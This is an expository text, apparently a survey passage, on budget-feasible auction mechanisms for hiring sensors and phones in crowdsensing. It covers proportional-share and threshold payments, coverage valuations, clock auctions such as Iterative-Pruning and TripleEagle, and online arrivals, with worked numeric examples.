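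If a device's work is indivisible, the platform can hire the device with a probability equal to the fraction. The mechanism is then truthful in expectation rather than universally truthful, and the total payment can exceed its target by at most the largest single cost, which the platform can set aside beforehand. Liu and colleagues report that Klumper and Schäfer found a deterministic mechanism with a ratio of 2.62 for divisible work outside large markets, provided no device costs more than the budget.

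### Why 63 percent is the limit

Anari and colleagues also proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in every large market, even if it uses randomness and keeps to the budget only on average. Their proof uses a very large number of equally valuable devices with costs drawn from one distribution. The probability that a device costs x dollars or less is F(x) = 1/(e(1 − x)), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e. About 37 percent of the devices cost nothing, the most expensive cost about 63 cents, and the average cost is 1 − 2/e dollars, or about 26 cents. The budget is this average times the number of devices, so a platform that knew every device's cost could hire nearly all of them.

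If the platform offers a device p dollars, the device accepts with probability F(p), so the expected payment is p·F(p). For this distribution, p·F(p) equals F(p) − 1/e. The platform therefore gets about 37 percent of the devices for nothing, but each further hire adds a full dollar to the expected payment, because raising the price also increases the payment to devices that would have accepted less.

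Every truthful mechanism amounts to offering each device a price, possibly random, that does not depend on its own bid. Here the expected payment rises linearly with the number of hires, so the platform gains nothing by varying the price across devices or randomizing it. With a budget of 26 cents per device, it can hire 37 percent of the devices for nothing and another 26 percent for a dollar each, for a total of 63 percent.

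### Doing better in ordinary markets

A mechanism designed for the worst case can perform poorly in easier cases. In the example of the sixty monitors, the logarithmic curve obtains only about 38 monitor-months, compared with 45 for the scheme that buys half a month from the expensive monitors. *Beyond Worst-Case Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2022) gives a simpler case in which every device costs $1 and the budget is $1 per device. Offering everyone $1 hires them all, but the mechanism of Anari and colleagues obtains only 63 percent. In simulations with costs drawn from common distributions such as the uniform and the normal, it again stayed close to 63 percent, while a single falling price did considerably better.

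Rubinstein and Zhao replace the curve with a lottery between two prices per unit of value, offering each device the higher price with probability t and the lower one otherwise. For the sixty monitors, each offer would be $2 or $0 with equal probability, which again yields 45 monitor-months on average. To find the prices without knowing the costs, the platform splits the devices at random into two halves and uses the bids in each half to set the offers for the other, so no device can affect its own offer.

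In a large market with additive values, this mechanism does at least nearly as well on every instance as any mechanism that applies the same rule to every device's cost per unit of value, including the single price and the logarithmic curve. The worst-case limit of 63 percent still applies, but it depends on an unfavorable combination of budget and costs. In the market that Anari and colleagues used for their proof, a budget two and a half times as large would be enough to hire every device at a single price. Rubinstein and Zhao therefore also studied a fixed market with a random budget, where their mechanism always averages more than 63 percent. But for any distribution of budgets, every mechanism averages at most 85.4 percent in some market.

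They suggest that a buyer could estimate the costs from records of past bids. A platform that buys sensor readings every month would have such records, but devices would have a reason to inflate their bids if they expected those bids to affect next month's prices.

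## Devices whose contributions overlap

Two air monitors on the same street measure nearly the same air, so a platform that has hired one gains little from the other. With a coverage valuation, the platform divides the city into cells and counts each covered cell once. If some cells matter more, such as those around a school, the platform can give each cell a weight and add up the weights of the covered cells. Coverage is submodular, and it is also monotone because hiring another sensor never lowers the total value.

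Plain coverage assigns no value to a second reading of the same cell, although a second sensor would help the platform spot a faulty one. The platform could instead count the first reading of a cell as 1 and the second as 0.3, for example. The valuation would still be submodular, so the mechanisms below would still apply.

Devices' contributions can also overlap when the devices can do the same job. Suppose each device can take on at most one task, and the value of a set of devices is the value of the best assignment of its members to tasks. Jalaly and Tardos point out in *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations* that this valuation is also monotone and submodular.

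With additive valuations, the platform ranks devices once, by cost per unit of value. When contributions overlap, it has to update the ranking after every hire. At each step, it divides each remaining device's bid by the device's marginal contribution (the value it would add to those already hired) and hires the device with the lowest ratio. This is called the greedy order. For coverage, this means hiring the device with the lowest bid per newly covered cell.

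When contributions overlap, finding the most valuable set is NP-hard even if the platform knows every device's cost, so no known algorithm does it quickly for large numbers of devices. If all devices cost the same, choosing them in greedy order obtains at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 percent, and more elaborate versions achieve this when costs differ. The 63 percent limit here comes from the platform's limited computing time. Large additive markets have the same limit, but there it comes from the devices' private information.

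### Why proportional shares stop being truthful

Suppose the budget is $60, each cell is worth 1, and three sensors are available.

| Sensor | Cells covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1–6 | $10 |
| Q | 4–9 | $12 |
| R | 10–12 | $6 |

In the natural extension of the proportional-share rule, the buyer considers the sensors in greedy order. The buyer hires the next sensor if that sensor's price per new cell is at most the budget divided by the number of cells covered so far, including the new ones. Each hired sensor then receives an equal share of the budget for every cell it added.

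If all three sensors bid their costs, P comes first at about $1.67 per cell. R would then add three cells at $2 each, while Q would add only cells 7 to 9, at $4 each, so R comes second and Q last. Together the three sensors cover 12 cells, which allows $5 per cell, so the platform hires them all.

If Q bids $9 instead of $12, its price is $1.50 per cell and it comes first. The platform now credits Q with all six of its cells and P with only three.

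| Q's bid | Order | Payment to P | Payment to Q | Payment to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 (honest) | P, R, Q | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| $9 | Q, R, P | $15 | $30 | $15 |

The lie raises Q's profit from $3 to $18. The platform covers the same cells for the same money, and P bears the loss. P could respond by underbidding Q, and the two would then keep undercutting each other to be first.

When contributions overlap, unlike with additive values, a device can change the value on which its payment is based, because its bid affects its place in the order and its marginal contribution depends on that place. Singer considered replacing marginal contributions with Shapley values, which average a device's contribution over all possible orders. This removes the advantage of coming first, but he showed that such a rule cannot guarantee a ratio better than √n, so with 100 devices it could guarantee no more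 than a tenth of the optimum.

### Finding the thresholds

The selection rule is still monotone, since a lower bid can only move a device forward. The platform can therefore keep the rule and pay each device its threshold, but it needs a new way to calculate that threshold.

Singer's method starts by running the rule without the device. It then considers each place in the resulting order where the device could enter. To be hired in a given place, the device must bid low enough to go ahead of whichever device holds that place, and its bid must also be within the share of the budget allowed there. The lower of these two limits is the highest bid that works in that place. Since the device needs only one place, its threshold is the highest such bid over all places:

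θᵢ = maxⱼ min(mᵢⱼ · cⱼ/mⱼ, mᵢⱼ · B/V(Tⱼ₋₁ ∪ {i})).

Here Tⱼ₋₁ is the set of the first j − 1 devices in the order without i, mᵢⱼ is the value device i would add to that set, and cⱼ/mⱼ is the jth device's cost per unit of value. The last place to check is just after the last hired device. The calculation for Q follows.

| Place | Cells Q would add | Highest bid that takes the place | Highest bid within the share | Lower of the two |
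|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ahead of P | 6 | $10 | $60 | $10 |
| Second, ahead of R | 3 | $6 | $20 | $6 |
| Third, after both | 3 | no limit | $15 | $15 |

Q's threshold is $15, so it receives $15 whether it bids $9 or $12. P and R also have thresholds of $15, so the payments total $45. When the devices bid honestly, P adds six cells, but it could bid up to $15 and still be hired last, when it would add only three.

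In other cases the thresholds add up to more than the budget. Suppose the platform again has $60. Sensor X covers cells 1–10 at a cost of $5, Y covers cells 11–20 at $29, and Z covers cells 10–15 at $16. The rule hires X and then Y, which together cover all 20 cells and leave nothing for Z to add. Y's threshold is $30, which is ten cells at $3 each, and X's is $36, so the platform would owe $66.

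X receives the extra money because its bid affects who else is hired. If X bids $36, Z comes first and covers half of Y's cells. Y's remaining cells then cost $5.80 each, so X comes next, adding nine cells at $4 each. The platform has then covered 15 cells instead of 20, so the share rises from $3 to $4 per cell. X is therefore hired at a price the platform could not have afforded if Y had stayed in.

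### Using only part of the budget

Singer's solution is to run the selection rule with a fraction of the budget, so that the resulting thresholds fit within the whole. The proof shows that no threshold exceeds the device's proportional share by more than a factor of (6e − 2)/(e − 1), or about 8.3. The mechanism also sets aside half the budget for one valuable device that it adds to the greedy set automatically. The greedy rule is left with a budget of

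B′ = B · (e − 1)/(12e − 4),

which is about 6 percent of B. Out of $60, this is $3.60.

Like the randomized mechanism for additive valuations, Singer's mechanism chooses at random between the greedy set and the single most valuable device, which receives the whole budget if chosen. This guards against missing one very valuable device.

Singer's paper gives the ratio as (52e² − 20e)/(e − 1)², or about 112. Chen and colleagues cite the same figure, though the survey by Liu and colleagues lists 233.83. A ratio of 112 guarantees less than 1 percent of the optimum, though Singer noted that a tighter analysis might improve it. With P, Q and R, the mechanism hires only one sensor and covers half the cells, because $3.60 is not enough to hire any of them through the greedy rule. Singer's result mattered because it was the first to show that a constant ratio is possible, however many devices there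 are and however they overlap.

### Why the platform cannot simply take the better option

One rule is to hire either the greedy set or the single most valuable device, whichever is worth more. Even with additive valuations, this rule can exceed the budget. When devices' contributions overlap, a device can also lose because it lowered its bid.

Suppose the budget is $60. Sensor J covers cells 1–6 and bids $15, K covers cells 4–13 and bids $30, and L covers cells 14–25 and bids $58. The proportional-share rule selects J first, at $2.50 per cell. K then adds seven cells at about $4.29 each, which is within the limit of $4.62 per cell (the $60 budget divided by the 13 cells J and K cover together). The platform hires J and K because this greedy set covers 13 cells, while L alone covers 12.

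Now suppose K lowers its bid to $20. K ranks first at $2 per cell and covers half of J's cells. J's other three cells cost $5 each, which is too much for the platform to hire J, and L is also too expensive to add. The greedy set is just K, with ten cells, so the platform prefers L. K loses the job by lowering its bid, so no payment rule can make this selection truthful.

For coverage, Singer avoids randomness by having the platform compare the most valuable device with the optimum of a relaxed problem, in which it can hire fractions of the other devices. The platform can compute this relaxed optimum exactly in polynomial time, and the optimum never falls when a device lowers its bid. The true optimum is at least 1 − 1/e of the relaxed one, so the comparison is accurate enough to keep the ratio constant.

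### Why half the budget is enough

Singer's mechanism leaves the greedy rule with 6 percent of the budget because the bound on the thresholds is loose. Chen and colleagues proved a much tighter bound, which lets the rule use half the budget. Their rule hires the next device in greedy order if

cₖ ≤ (B/2) · mₖ/V(Sₖ),

where mₖ is its marginal contribution and V(Sₖ) is the value of the hired set with the device included.

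The threshold payment to each hired device i is provably at most mᵢB/V(S), its proportional share of the whole budget B, where mᵢ is the device's marginal contribution and S is the final set of hired devices. The marginal contributions add up to V(S), so the payments add up to at most B.

The proof is by contradiction. Each device in the hired set S costs at most B/(2V(S)) per unit of value, so together they cost at most B/2. Suppose device i could bid more than mᵢB/V(S) and still be hired, after some set T. It would come no earlier than before, so it would add at most mᵢ and its price per unit of value would be above B/V(S). Since the greedy order always takes the cheapest device next, the devices of S not yet hired must cost at least as much per unit. They cost at most B/2 in total, so they can add less than V(S)/2. Hence T and device i must already be worth more than V(S)/2. The rule then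 allows a price per unit of at most (B/2)/V(T ∪ {i}), which is less than B/V(S), so device i could not have been hired at that bid.

In the example with X, Y and Z, the platform now hires only X. It pays X its threshold of about $26.67, the bid at which Z would go ahead of X. This is well within the $60 budget, but the platform covers 10 cells instead of 20. With P, Q and R, the rule hires P for $12 and R for $10, covering 9 of the 12 cells and leaving $38 unspent.

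Chen and colleagues' randomized mechanism runs this rule with probability 3/5 and otherwise pays the whole budget to the most valuable device. With P, Q and R, it covers 3/5 · 9 + 2/5 · 6 = 7.8 cells on average. They proved a ratio of 5e/(e − 1), or about 7.91.

Their deterministic mechanism has a ratio of 8.34. As in their mechanism for additive valuations, the platform first sets aside the most valuable device, then compares its value with the optimum of the others. If about 7.34 times the device's value is at least that optimum, the platform hires only that device. Otherwise, it runs the half-budget rule.

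Finding the exact optimum may take exponential time. The platform cannot safely substitute an approximation from an ordinary greedy algorithm, because the approximation may rise when a device raises its bid, whereas the true optimum cannot. Jalaly and Tardos give an extreme case in which every device outside the best set raises its bid above the budget. Only the best set is then affordable, so an algorithm that previously missed it will find it.

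### From 7.91 to 5 without changing the mechanism

Jalaly and Tardos improved the randomized ratio to 5 by analysing the same mechanism more carefully. Chen and colleagues had compared the hired set with the set the platform would buy in greedy order if it knew all the costs and could spend the whole budget on them. Since the greedy order guarantees only 63 percent of the optimum, this comparison introduced a factor of e/(e − 1).

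Jalaly and Tardos compared the hired set with the optimum directly. Let S be the set hired by the half-budget rule and S⁺ the same set with the first rejected device added. Every device outside S costs more than B/(2V(S⁺)) per unit of value that it would add to S. The optimum costs at most B in total, so its devices can add less than 2V(S⁺) to S. The optimum is therefore less than

V(S) + 2V(S⁺) ≤ 3V(S) + 2v*,

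where v* is the value of the most valuable device. The mechanism obtains (3V(S) + 2v*)/5 on average, which is more than a fifth of the optimum.

A small example shows that this analysis cannot be improved. Suppose the budget is $60, one device is free and worth 1, and four others cost $15 each and are worth very slightly less than 1. The half-budget rule hires the free device but rejects the next one, because its share of $30 between the two devices would be slightly less than $15. The free device is also the most valuable, so the platform obtains 1 whichever option it chooses, while the optimum is almost 5. The devices' contributions do not overlap in this example, and the proportional-share rule for additive valuations would have hired three devices, so the loss comes from holding back half the budget as a precaution.

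Jalaly and Tardos also considered a platform with unlimited computing time, which can find the exact optimum for the reported costs. They showed that it can hire devices in greedy order until it reaches half the optimal value, without checking individual bids against a share of the budget, and the threshold payments still stay within the budget. Choosing between this set and the most valuable device with equal probability gives an approximation ratio of 4, and a deterministic version gives 4.56.

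Platforms that use falling prices instead of sealed bids can now get better approximation ratios in polynomial time. *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (2021) achieved a ratio of 4.75 without randomness, and *Compensation Design* cites a more recent ratio of 3.798 as the best known for monotone submodular valuations.

### Many small devices

If every device is worth very little compared with the optimum, the term 2v* almost disappears and the half-budget rule alone has a ratio close to 3, so the platform does not need to choose at random. Jalaly and Tardos define a large market this way, by value rather than by cost. They report that Singla and Krause's mechanism for community sensing had a ratio of 4.75 in large markets. Anari and colleagues reduced the ratio to 3, or to 2 with unlimited computing time.

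Jalaly and Tardos reached an approximation ratio of 1 + e/(e − 1), or about 2.58, in polynomial time by running two rules and hiring only the devices that both select. The first works like the half-budget rule but uses about 63 percent of the budget. The second ignores the budget and goes through the devices in greedy order until their combined value reaches about 61 percent of an estimate of the optimum. The platform calculates this estimate separately for each device, leaving that device out so that it cannot influence the threshold used to test it.

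Hiring fewer devices than either rule would select makes it possible to loosen both rules, because each prevents overpayment that the other would allow. Suppose a hired device raises its bid above its proportional share of the whole budget. If it is now considered late, once it and the devices ahead of it are worth at least 63 percent of the original hired set, the first rule rejects it as too expensive. If it is considered earlier, the devices in the optimum that are still waiting would add more value than the whole original hired set. They cannot all be more expensive per unit of value than the device, because the optimum would then cost more than the budget. At least one of them would therefore have been considered before it, so this case cannot occur.

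A device's threshold under the combined rule is the lower of its thresholds under the two separate rules. The selection is monotone because a hired device that lowers its bid stays hired under both rules. Liu and colleagues' survey prints the ratio as 1 + e, but that would be about 3.72.

### Paying phone users to map noise

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2017) applied these ideas to phones in *A Budget Feasible Incentive Mechanism for Weighted Coverage Maximization in Mobile Crowdsensing*. Their auction, BEACON, is for a platform that assigns each region a weight and tries to maximize the total weight of the regions covered. It combines a monotone, polynomial-time selection algorithm with payments based on proportional shares. They proved that BEACON is truthful, stays within the budget and has a constant approximation ratio. They also set up a system that used phones to map noise on a campus,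 and evaluated BEACON on its readings.

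## Descending price offers instead of sealed bids

The mechanisms of Singer, Chen and colleagues, and Jalaly and Tardos all use sealed bids. Each owner privately reports a cost, and the platform decides whom to hire and what to pay. An honest bid is the owner's best choice, but the owner can hardly check this. When sensors overlap, calculating a sensor's threshold requires every rival's bid and coverage, plus a rerun of the selection without that sensor. The owner also has to trust the platform with the bid. If a sensor bids $12 and its threshold is $15, a dishonest platform could pay $12.50 and claim that this was the threshold. *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* reports that bidders often lie even in provably truthful auctions, partly because they find truthfulness hard to verify.

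In a clock auction, the platform offers a device a price, and the device accepts or refuses. A device that refuses leaves the auction permanently. One that accepts may get further offers, but never a higher one. At the end, the platform chooses the winners from the remaining devices and pays each winner the last price it accepted. The platform calculates every offer from public information: the budget, the valuation function and devices' earlier answers. A simple case is the single falling price that Anari and colleagues used to describe the proportional-share rule. The two mechanisms of Gravin and colleagues for additive valuations can also run as clock auctions.

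### What falling prices guarantee

Suppose again that the platform needs two of three monitors, which cost $8, $12 and $18. With sealed bids, each winner received its threshold of $18. In a clock auction, the platform offers all three the same price and lowers it until only two remain. The $18 monitor leaves when the price drops below its cost, and the winners again receive about $18 each, but owners can see much more easily that honesty is in their interest.

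The economist Shengwu Li defined this property in 2017. An auction is obviously strategyproof if, whenever an honest device and a lying one would first act differently, the worst outcome from honesty is at least as good as the best outcome from the lie. Suppose the $12 monitor is offered $15. If it refuses, it earns zero. If it accepts and stays honest, it earns at least zero, because it can leave once the price falls below $12. If the offer is instead $10, refusing earns zero and accepting can't earn more, since the price never rises. The owner only has to compare the price with the cost. A sealed-bid auction fails this test because an honest bid of $12 might lose and earn nothing, while a bid of $15 might win at a large profit. Honesty is still the best choice in that auction, but to see why, the owner has to hold the rivals' bids fixed and reason through the cases.

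Clock auctions are also weakly group-strategyproof, which means that no group of devices can coordinate its lies so that every member gains. The first member to lie faces the same offer it would have faced if the whole group were honest, because everyone has answered honestly until then. If it refuses a price that covers its cost, it leaves with nothing. If it accepts a price below its cost, it can never make a profit, because later offers are no higher. As with sealed bids, however, the $18 monitor can raise the winners' payments to $30 at no loss to itself, in this case by leaving early. Its owner gains from this if it also owns one of the winners or if the winners share their profit with it.

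Offers depend only on public information, so any owner can check an offer by recalculating it if the platform publishes its valuation function and the record of answers. This check works only if the answers are genuine, since a platform could use fake devices to push prices down.

Winners never reveal their exact costs, even to the platform. The monitor with an $8 cost discloses only that its cost is no more than about $18. This privacy is called unconditional because it doesn't depend on encryption or on anyone's promise. It also eases a winner's worry that the platform will use this month's costs to set next month's prices. Losers reveal more, since a monitor that accepts $18.50 and refuses $18 has disclosed its cost to within 50 cents.

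Clock auctions give the designer fewer selection rules to choose from. The economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal proved that these auctions correspond to algorithms that start with all the devices and remove the least attractive one at each step. The greedy order for overlapping sensors instead adds devices one at a time, measuring each against those already chosen. An algorithm that removes devices cannot calculate how much each will contribute, because the final set is still undecided. However, the clock auction format guarantees truthfulness, so designers don't have to prove it separately for each new mechanism.

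### Guessing the optimum

The mechanism in *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions*, called Iterative-Pruning, deals with this difficulty by guessing the optimum. The first guess is v*, the value of the most valuable device, and the platform doubles the guess at the start of each round. In each round it builds a new group from nothing, repeatedly turning to the device that would add most to the group. It offers that device the lower of its previous price and

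m · B/G,

where m is the device's marginal contribution to the group and G is the current guess. If the contributions of the devices that accept add up to G, their prices add up to at most B.

Suppose the budget is $60 and v* is 10. When the guess is 20, the platform offers up to $3 per unit of value, so a device that adds 6 units is offered $18. When the guess is 40, the offer for the same contribution is $9. Once a group reaches the guess, the platform holds it in reserve and tries to reach twice the value with the other devices. If it succeeds, the new group becomes the reserve, and the old group's members receive offers again. The auction ends when every device that has not refused belongs to one of the last two groups.

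The platform then compares two options. The first is the reserve group, without its last member if the group is over budget. The second is the newest group, or as much of it as the budget allows, plus as many reserve devices as the remaining money will buy. The platform could use any other algorithm for this final choice without giving devices a reason to lie, because the prices no longer change.

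Refusals limit how much value the platform can have missed. A device that refused in one of the last two rounds costs more than m · B/G, where G is the final guess or half of it. With a budget of B, even a fully informed platform could therefore get at most G of extra value from such devices. Devices that left earlier refused offers based on guesses of G/4 or less. The total missed value from both groups is less than 1.5G. Comparing this bound with the two final options gives a ratio of 4.75 for monotone submodular valuations. In some cases the mechanism's ratio is close to 4.5, so a better proof could improve the guarantee only slightly.

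Iterative-Pruning was the first deterministic polynomial-time truthful mechanism to achieve a constant ratio for all these valuations. Its guarantee applies to every purchase, not only on average as with a randomized mechanism. Owners may also find it hard to verify that a platform made its random choices as promised.

### One offer for each device

With 1,000 devices, the optimum can be up to 1,000 times v*, so the platform may need about ten guesses and may approach the same device several times. Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Triple Eagle* (2023), object that sellers may lose patience and quit. Each exchange of messages also drains a battery-powered sensor. Their mechanism, TripleEagle, makes each device a single offer, provided no device costs more than the budget. A device that accepts is committed, but the platform may still decide not to hire it. If take-it-or-leave-it offers also bound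 the platform, they could not guarantee a constant ratio in this setting.

The platform first sets aside the most valuable device, u*, which is worth v* by itself. It approaches the others in any order and offers each one

p = B · m/(V(A) + αv*),

where A is the set of devices that have accepted so far, m is what the new device would add to A, and α is a constant of about 2.3. The price per unit of value falls as more devices accept, which Han and colleagues compare to the law of supply and demand. The term αv* acts as a ceiling. No device can add more than v*, so no offer made by this formula exceeds B/α, or about 43 percent of the budget.

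Suppose the budget is $60, u* is worth 10, and three other devices would add 6, 5 and 4 in the order the platform asks them. All three accept. Together they are worth more than u*, so the platform makes u* an offer by the same formula. Because u* overlaps with the other three, it would now add only 8.

| Device | Value it adds | Value already accepted | Offer | Offer per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
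| First | 6 | 0 | 60 · 6/23 = $15.65 | $2.61 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | 60 · 5/29 = $10.34 | $2.07 |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 60 · 4/34 = $7.06 | $1.76 |
| u* | 8 | 15 | 60 · 8/38 = $12.63 | $1.58 |

If u* also accepts, the platform hires all four devices for about $45.69 and gets a value of 23. If the second device had refused, the third would have received a higher offer, $8.28, for the same contribution. A device's answer can change later offers but not its own offer.

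The order of offers matters to devices because the same contribution earns more when the offer comes earlier. The truthfulness guarantee covers only how a device responds to an offer, so the platform should set the order itself rather than let devices compete for places.

Sometimes the accepted offers add up to more than the budget. Suppose two more devices, each adding 6 to the value, had accepted before the platform turned to u*. Their offers would have been $9.47 and $8.18, and u* would have received $9.60, for a total of $60.31. The platform then drops devices in the order they accepted until the rest fit the budget. It starts with the earliest because they have the highest prices per unit of value. Here it drops only the first device, which saves $15.65 and reduces the value from 35 to no less than 29.

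The platform needs a different procedure if the other devices that accept are together worth less than u*. Suppose only the first device accepts, so V(A) is 6. With probability α/(α + 2), about 53 percent, the platform hires u* alone and pays it the whole $60. Otherwise it hires the first device and offers u* the remaining $44.35. If u* accepts, the platform spends exactly its budget.

### Where the ratio of 4.3 comes from

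The proof starts with the devices that refused. Suppose the platform has made every device, including u*, an offer by the formula. A device that refused costs more than its offer, which was at least B/(V(A) + αv*) per unit of value. The optimum costs no more than B, so the devices in it that refused could add at most V(A) + αv* to A. Therefore

OPT ≤ 2V(A) + αv*,

where OPT is the full-information optimum. The platform reaches this stage only if V(A) is at least v*. If the accepted offers fit the budget, it hires all of A, and its ratio is at most 2 + α.

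If the offers exceed the budget, Han and colleagues show that the worst case for the bound is the one in which the platform drops only the first device. Let ρB be that device's offer. By the pricing formula, the device was worth ραv*, and since no device is worth more than v*, ρ is at most 1/α. The devices that remain, S, accepted offers totalling more than (1 − ρ)B, at no more than B/(ραv* + αv*) per unit of value. Hence

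V(S) ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)αv* ≥ (α − 1/α)v*.

For α = 2.3, the remaining devices are worth at least 1.87 times as much as u*. Dropping one device lowers the value by at most v*, so OPT is at most 2V(S) + (2 + α)v*, and the ratio is at most

2 + (2 + α)/(α − 1/α).

A larger α makes this second bound better and the first one, 2 + α, worse. The two are equal when α² − α − 3 = 0, which gives α = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.30, and a ratio of about 4.30.

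The random choice achieves the same ratio when the other devices are worth less than u*. Let T be the set the platform hires if it offers u* the leftover money. On average, the platform obtains

(αv* + 2V(T))/(α + 2),

so it is enough to show that OPT is at most 2V(T) + αv*. If u* accepts, or is not in the optimum, the earlier argument about refusals still works. If u* is in the optimum but refuses the leftover money, it must be so expensive that the optimum can spend little on anything else. The optimum is then at most (1 + 1/α)V(A) + 2v*, which is within the limit because α is greater than 2.

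Han and colleagues also give a deterministic version with a ratio of 2 + √6, or about 4.45. It starts with a fixed price per unit of value, B/(αv*), where α is now √6. This is about $2.45 in the example. If the devices that accept are together worth at least as much as u*, they can replace it, and the platform switches to the falling formula for every device it has not yet asked, including u*. If they never reach that value, the platform hires u* alone and pays it B.

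### Tests and later improvements

Han and colleagues tested both versions on a related problem, in which an advertiser with a fixed budget pays members of a social network to spread a message. They used data from three networks with between 28,843 and 82,168 members and gave each member a random cost between 0 and 1. TripleEagle reached 4 to 14 percent more people than Iterative-Pruning, and 55 to 122 percent more than the randomized mechanism for which Jalaly and Tardos proved a ratio of 5. These gaps are more uneven than the worst-case ratios of 4.3, 4.75 and 5 would suggest. The mechanism with the ratio of 5 spends its whole budget on a single member 40 percent of the time, whereas TripleEagle makes a random choice only when one member outweighs all the others who accept.

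The savings in computing were larger still. Iterative-Pruning evaluated the valuation function thousands of times as often as TripleEagle, whose evaluations grow only in proportion to the number of devices. The simulated members always answered honestly, so the tests compare the selection rules but don't show whether real people find price offers easier to trust than sealed bids. TripleEagle also has to wait for each answer before calculating the next offer. If each of 1,000 sensors took a second to reply, the auction would last about 17 minutes, while a platform can collect sealed bids all at once.

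In February 2025, *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) listed 4.3 and 4.45 as the best ratios for monotone submodular valuations. That December, at the internet economics conference WINE, Kai Han and Pinyan Lu presented *Improved Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Valuations: Beating 4 Deterministically in Linear Time* (2025), which describes a deterministic clock auction with a ratio of 3.798. The 4 in the title is the ratio that Jalaly and Tardos had achieved with randomness and unlimited computing time. *Compensation Design* cites 3.798 as the best known ratio for any mechanism, randomized or deterministic.

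### Devices that reduce the total value

All these ratios assume that hiring another device never lowers the total value, but wireless interference can make this false. Suppose three sensors share a radio channel. Each delivers readings worth 6 when it transmits alone, but every pair loses readings worth 4 because their signals collide. Two sensors are then worth 12 − 4 = 8, and three are worth 18 − 12 = 6. The sensors add 6, then 2, then −2, so the valuation is submodular but not monotone.

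In *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design for Non-Monotone Submodular Objectives* (2019), Amanatidis, Kleer and Schäfer gave the first polynomial-time truthful mechanisms with a constant approximation ratio for non-monotone submodular valuations. The ratio was 505, and later mechanisms reduced it, including a 2023 clock auction by He Huang and colleagues.

| Mechanism | Ratio | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
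| Amanatidis and colleagues | 505 | yes |
| *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* | 64 | no |
| Huang and colleagues | 27.4 | yes |
| Han and colleagues | 12 | yes |
| Han and Lu | 9.742 | yes |
| Cui and colleagues | 18.9 | no |

The proof for monotone valuations relies on the fact that adding the devices in A to the optimum cannot reduce its value. With interference it can, and a platform could fill its list with sensors that drown out the good ones. Amanatidis and colleagues avoided this by building two groups, A₁ and A₂, with no device in common. If O is the optimal set, submodularity gives

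V(O ∪ A₁) + V(O ∪ A₂) ≥ V(O) + V(O ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂) ≥ V(O),

where the last step requires only that no set have a negative value. At least one of the two groups therefore leaves half of the optimum's value intact.

The non-monotone version of TripleEagle assigns each device to the group to which it would add more, then applies the usual formula to that group. A device that would reduce the value of both groups gets a negative offer, which it refuses. Let A′ be the more valuable group. For either group Aᵢ, the earlier argument about refusals gives

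V(O ∪ Aᵢ) ≤ 3V(A′) + αv*.

The bound has one more V(A′) than in the monotone case because some devices in the optimum may have joined the other group. Adding the two inequalities shows that the optimum is at most 6V(A′) + 2αv*. With α = 3 and V(A′) at least v*, this is at most 12V(A′). If the accepted offers fit the budget, this gives the ratio in the table. Han and colleagues prove the same ratio for the other cases.

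The deterministic mechanism with a ratio of 64 combines two groups with the doubling guesses of Iterative-Pruning. Before each offer, it searches the remaining devices and both groups for the largest possible contribution. At the end, it runs another algorithm to remove devices that lower their group's value.

BFM-VM, by Cui and colleagues, omits both steps and has a ratio of 12 + 4√3, or about 18.9. They adapted it from their clock auction for maximizing value minus cost. That auction also lowers prices by raising a target by a constant factor each round, but it goes through the devices without ranking them first. Once a device joins one of the two groups, it can rejoin only that group in later rounds, so the groups never share a device. If a device would push its group above the target, the platform keeps it as a separate candidate and protects it from the next price cut, so that a valuable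 device doesn't leave too early. BFM-VM's running time grows as n log n, compared with n² log n for the mechanism with the ratio of 64.

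## Devices that arrive one at a time

A clock auction requires devices to stay connected until it ends, and it may turn away a device that has accepted an offer. A phone passing a busy junction may be within reach for only a minute. In the online version of the problem, devices arrive one at a time, and the platform must hire or permanently reject each one before the next arrives. The platform knows in advance how many devices will come and can see what each arriving device would add to those already hired, but each device's cost remains private.

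The competitive ratio of an online mechanism is the worst-case ratio of the full-information optimum to the mechanism's expected value. The optimum also assumes that every arrival is known in advance. Most results assume random order, where an adversary may choose the devices, their values and their costs, but every order of arrival is equally likely. The expected value averages over these orders and the mechanism's random choices.

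*Online Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design with Predictions* proves that no useful guarantee is possible if the adversary also sets the order. Suppose 100 devices arrive and each costs the whole budget, so the platform can hire only one. Each device is worth 100 times as much as the one before, until at some point the rest are worthless. Any device could be the last valuable one, so the platform would need a good chance of hiring each of them. These chances add up to at most 1, so at least one device has a chance of 1 percent or less. If that device is the last valuable one, the platform gets at most about 2 percent of the optimum on average. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of devices.

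When the order is random, Dynkin's classic rule handles this case. The platform lets the first 37 of the 100 devices pass, then hires the next one worth more than any of them. The platform hires the best device about 37 percent of the time. It pays the whole budget whatever the device's cost, so the device has no reason to misreport that cost.

### Prices based on a guess of the optimum

A platform that can afford many devices needs a price for each one. Online mechanisms generally use linear pricing, which offers an arriving device

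p = (B/t) · m,

where m is its marginal contribution to the devices already hired and t is a guess of the optimum. Iterative-Pruning calculates its offers in the same way, but it can correct a bad guess by going back to the same devices.

Suppose the budget is $60 and a long line of sensors arrives. Each costs $14 and adds 3 new cells to the area covered. A platform that knew the costs could hire four sensors and cover 12 cells.

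| Guess (t) | Offer for 3 cells | Sensors hired | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $30 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | $15 | 4 | 12 |
| 24 | $7.50 | 0 | 0 |

If the guess is too low, the offers are too generous and the money runs out early, but if it is too high, the offers are too small and the sensors refuse them.

The guess does not have to be exact. Suppose t is half the optimum and each device is small. If the budget runs out, the platform has paid B/t per unit of value, so it has collected about t, or half the optimum. If the budget lasts, every device in the optimum that the platform did not hire refused its offer. As with TripleEagle, these devices together could have added less than t, so the hired set is worth at least half the optimum. This argument works for any order of arrival once the platform has t, and random order lets the platform find it.

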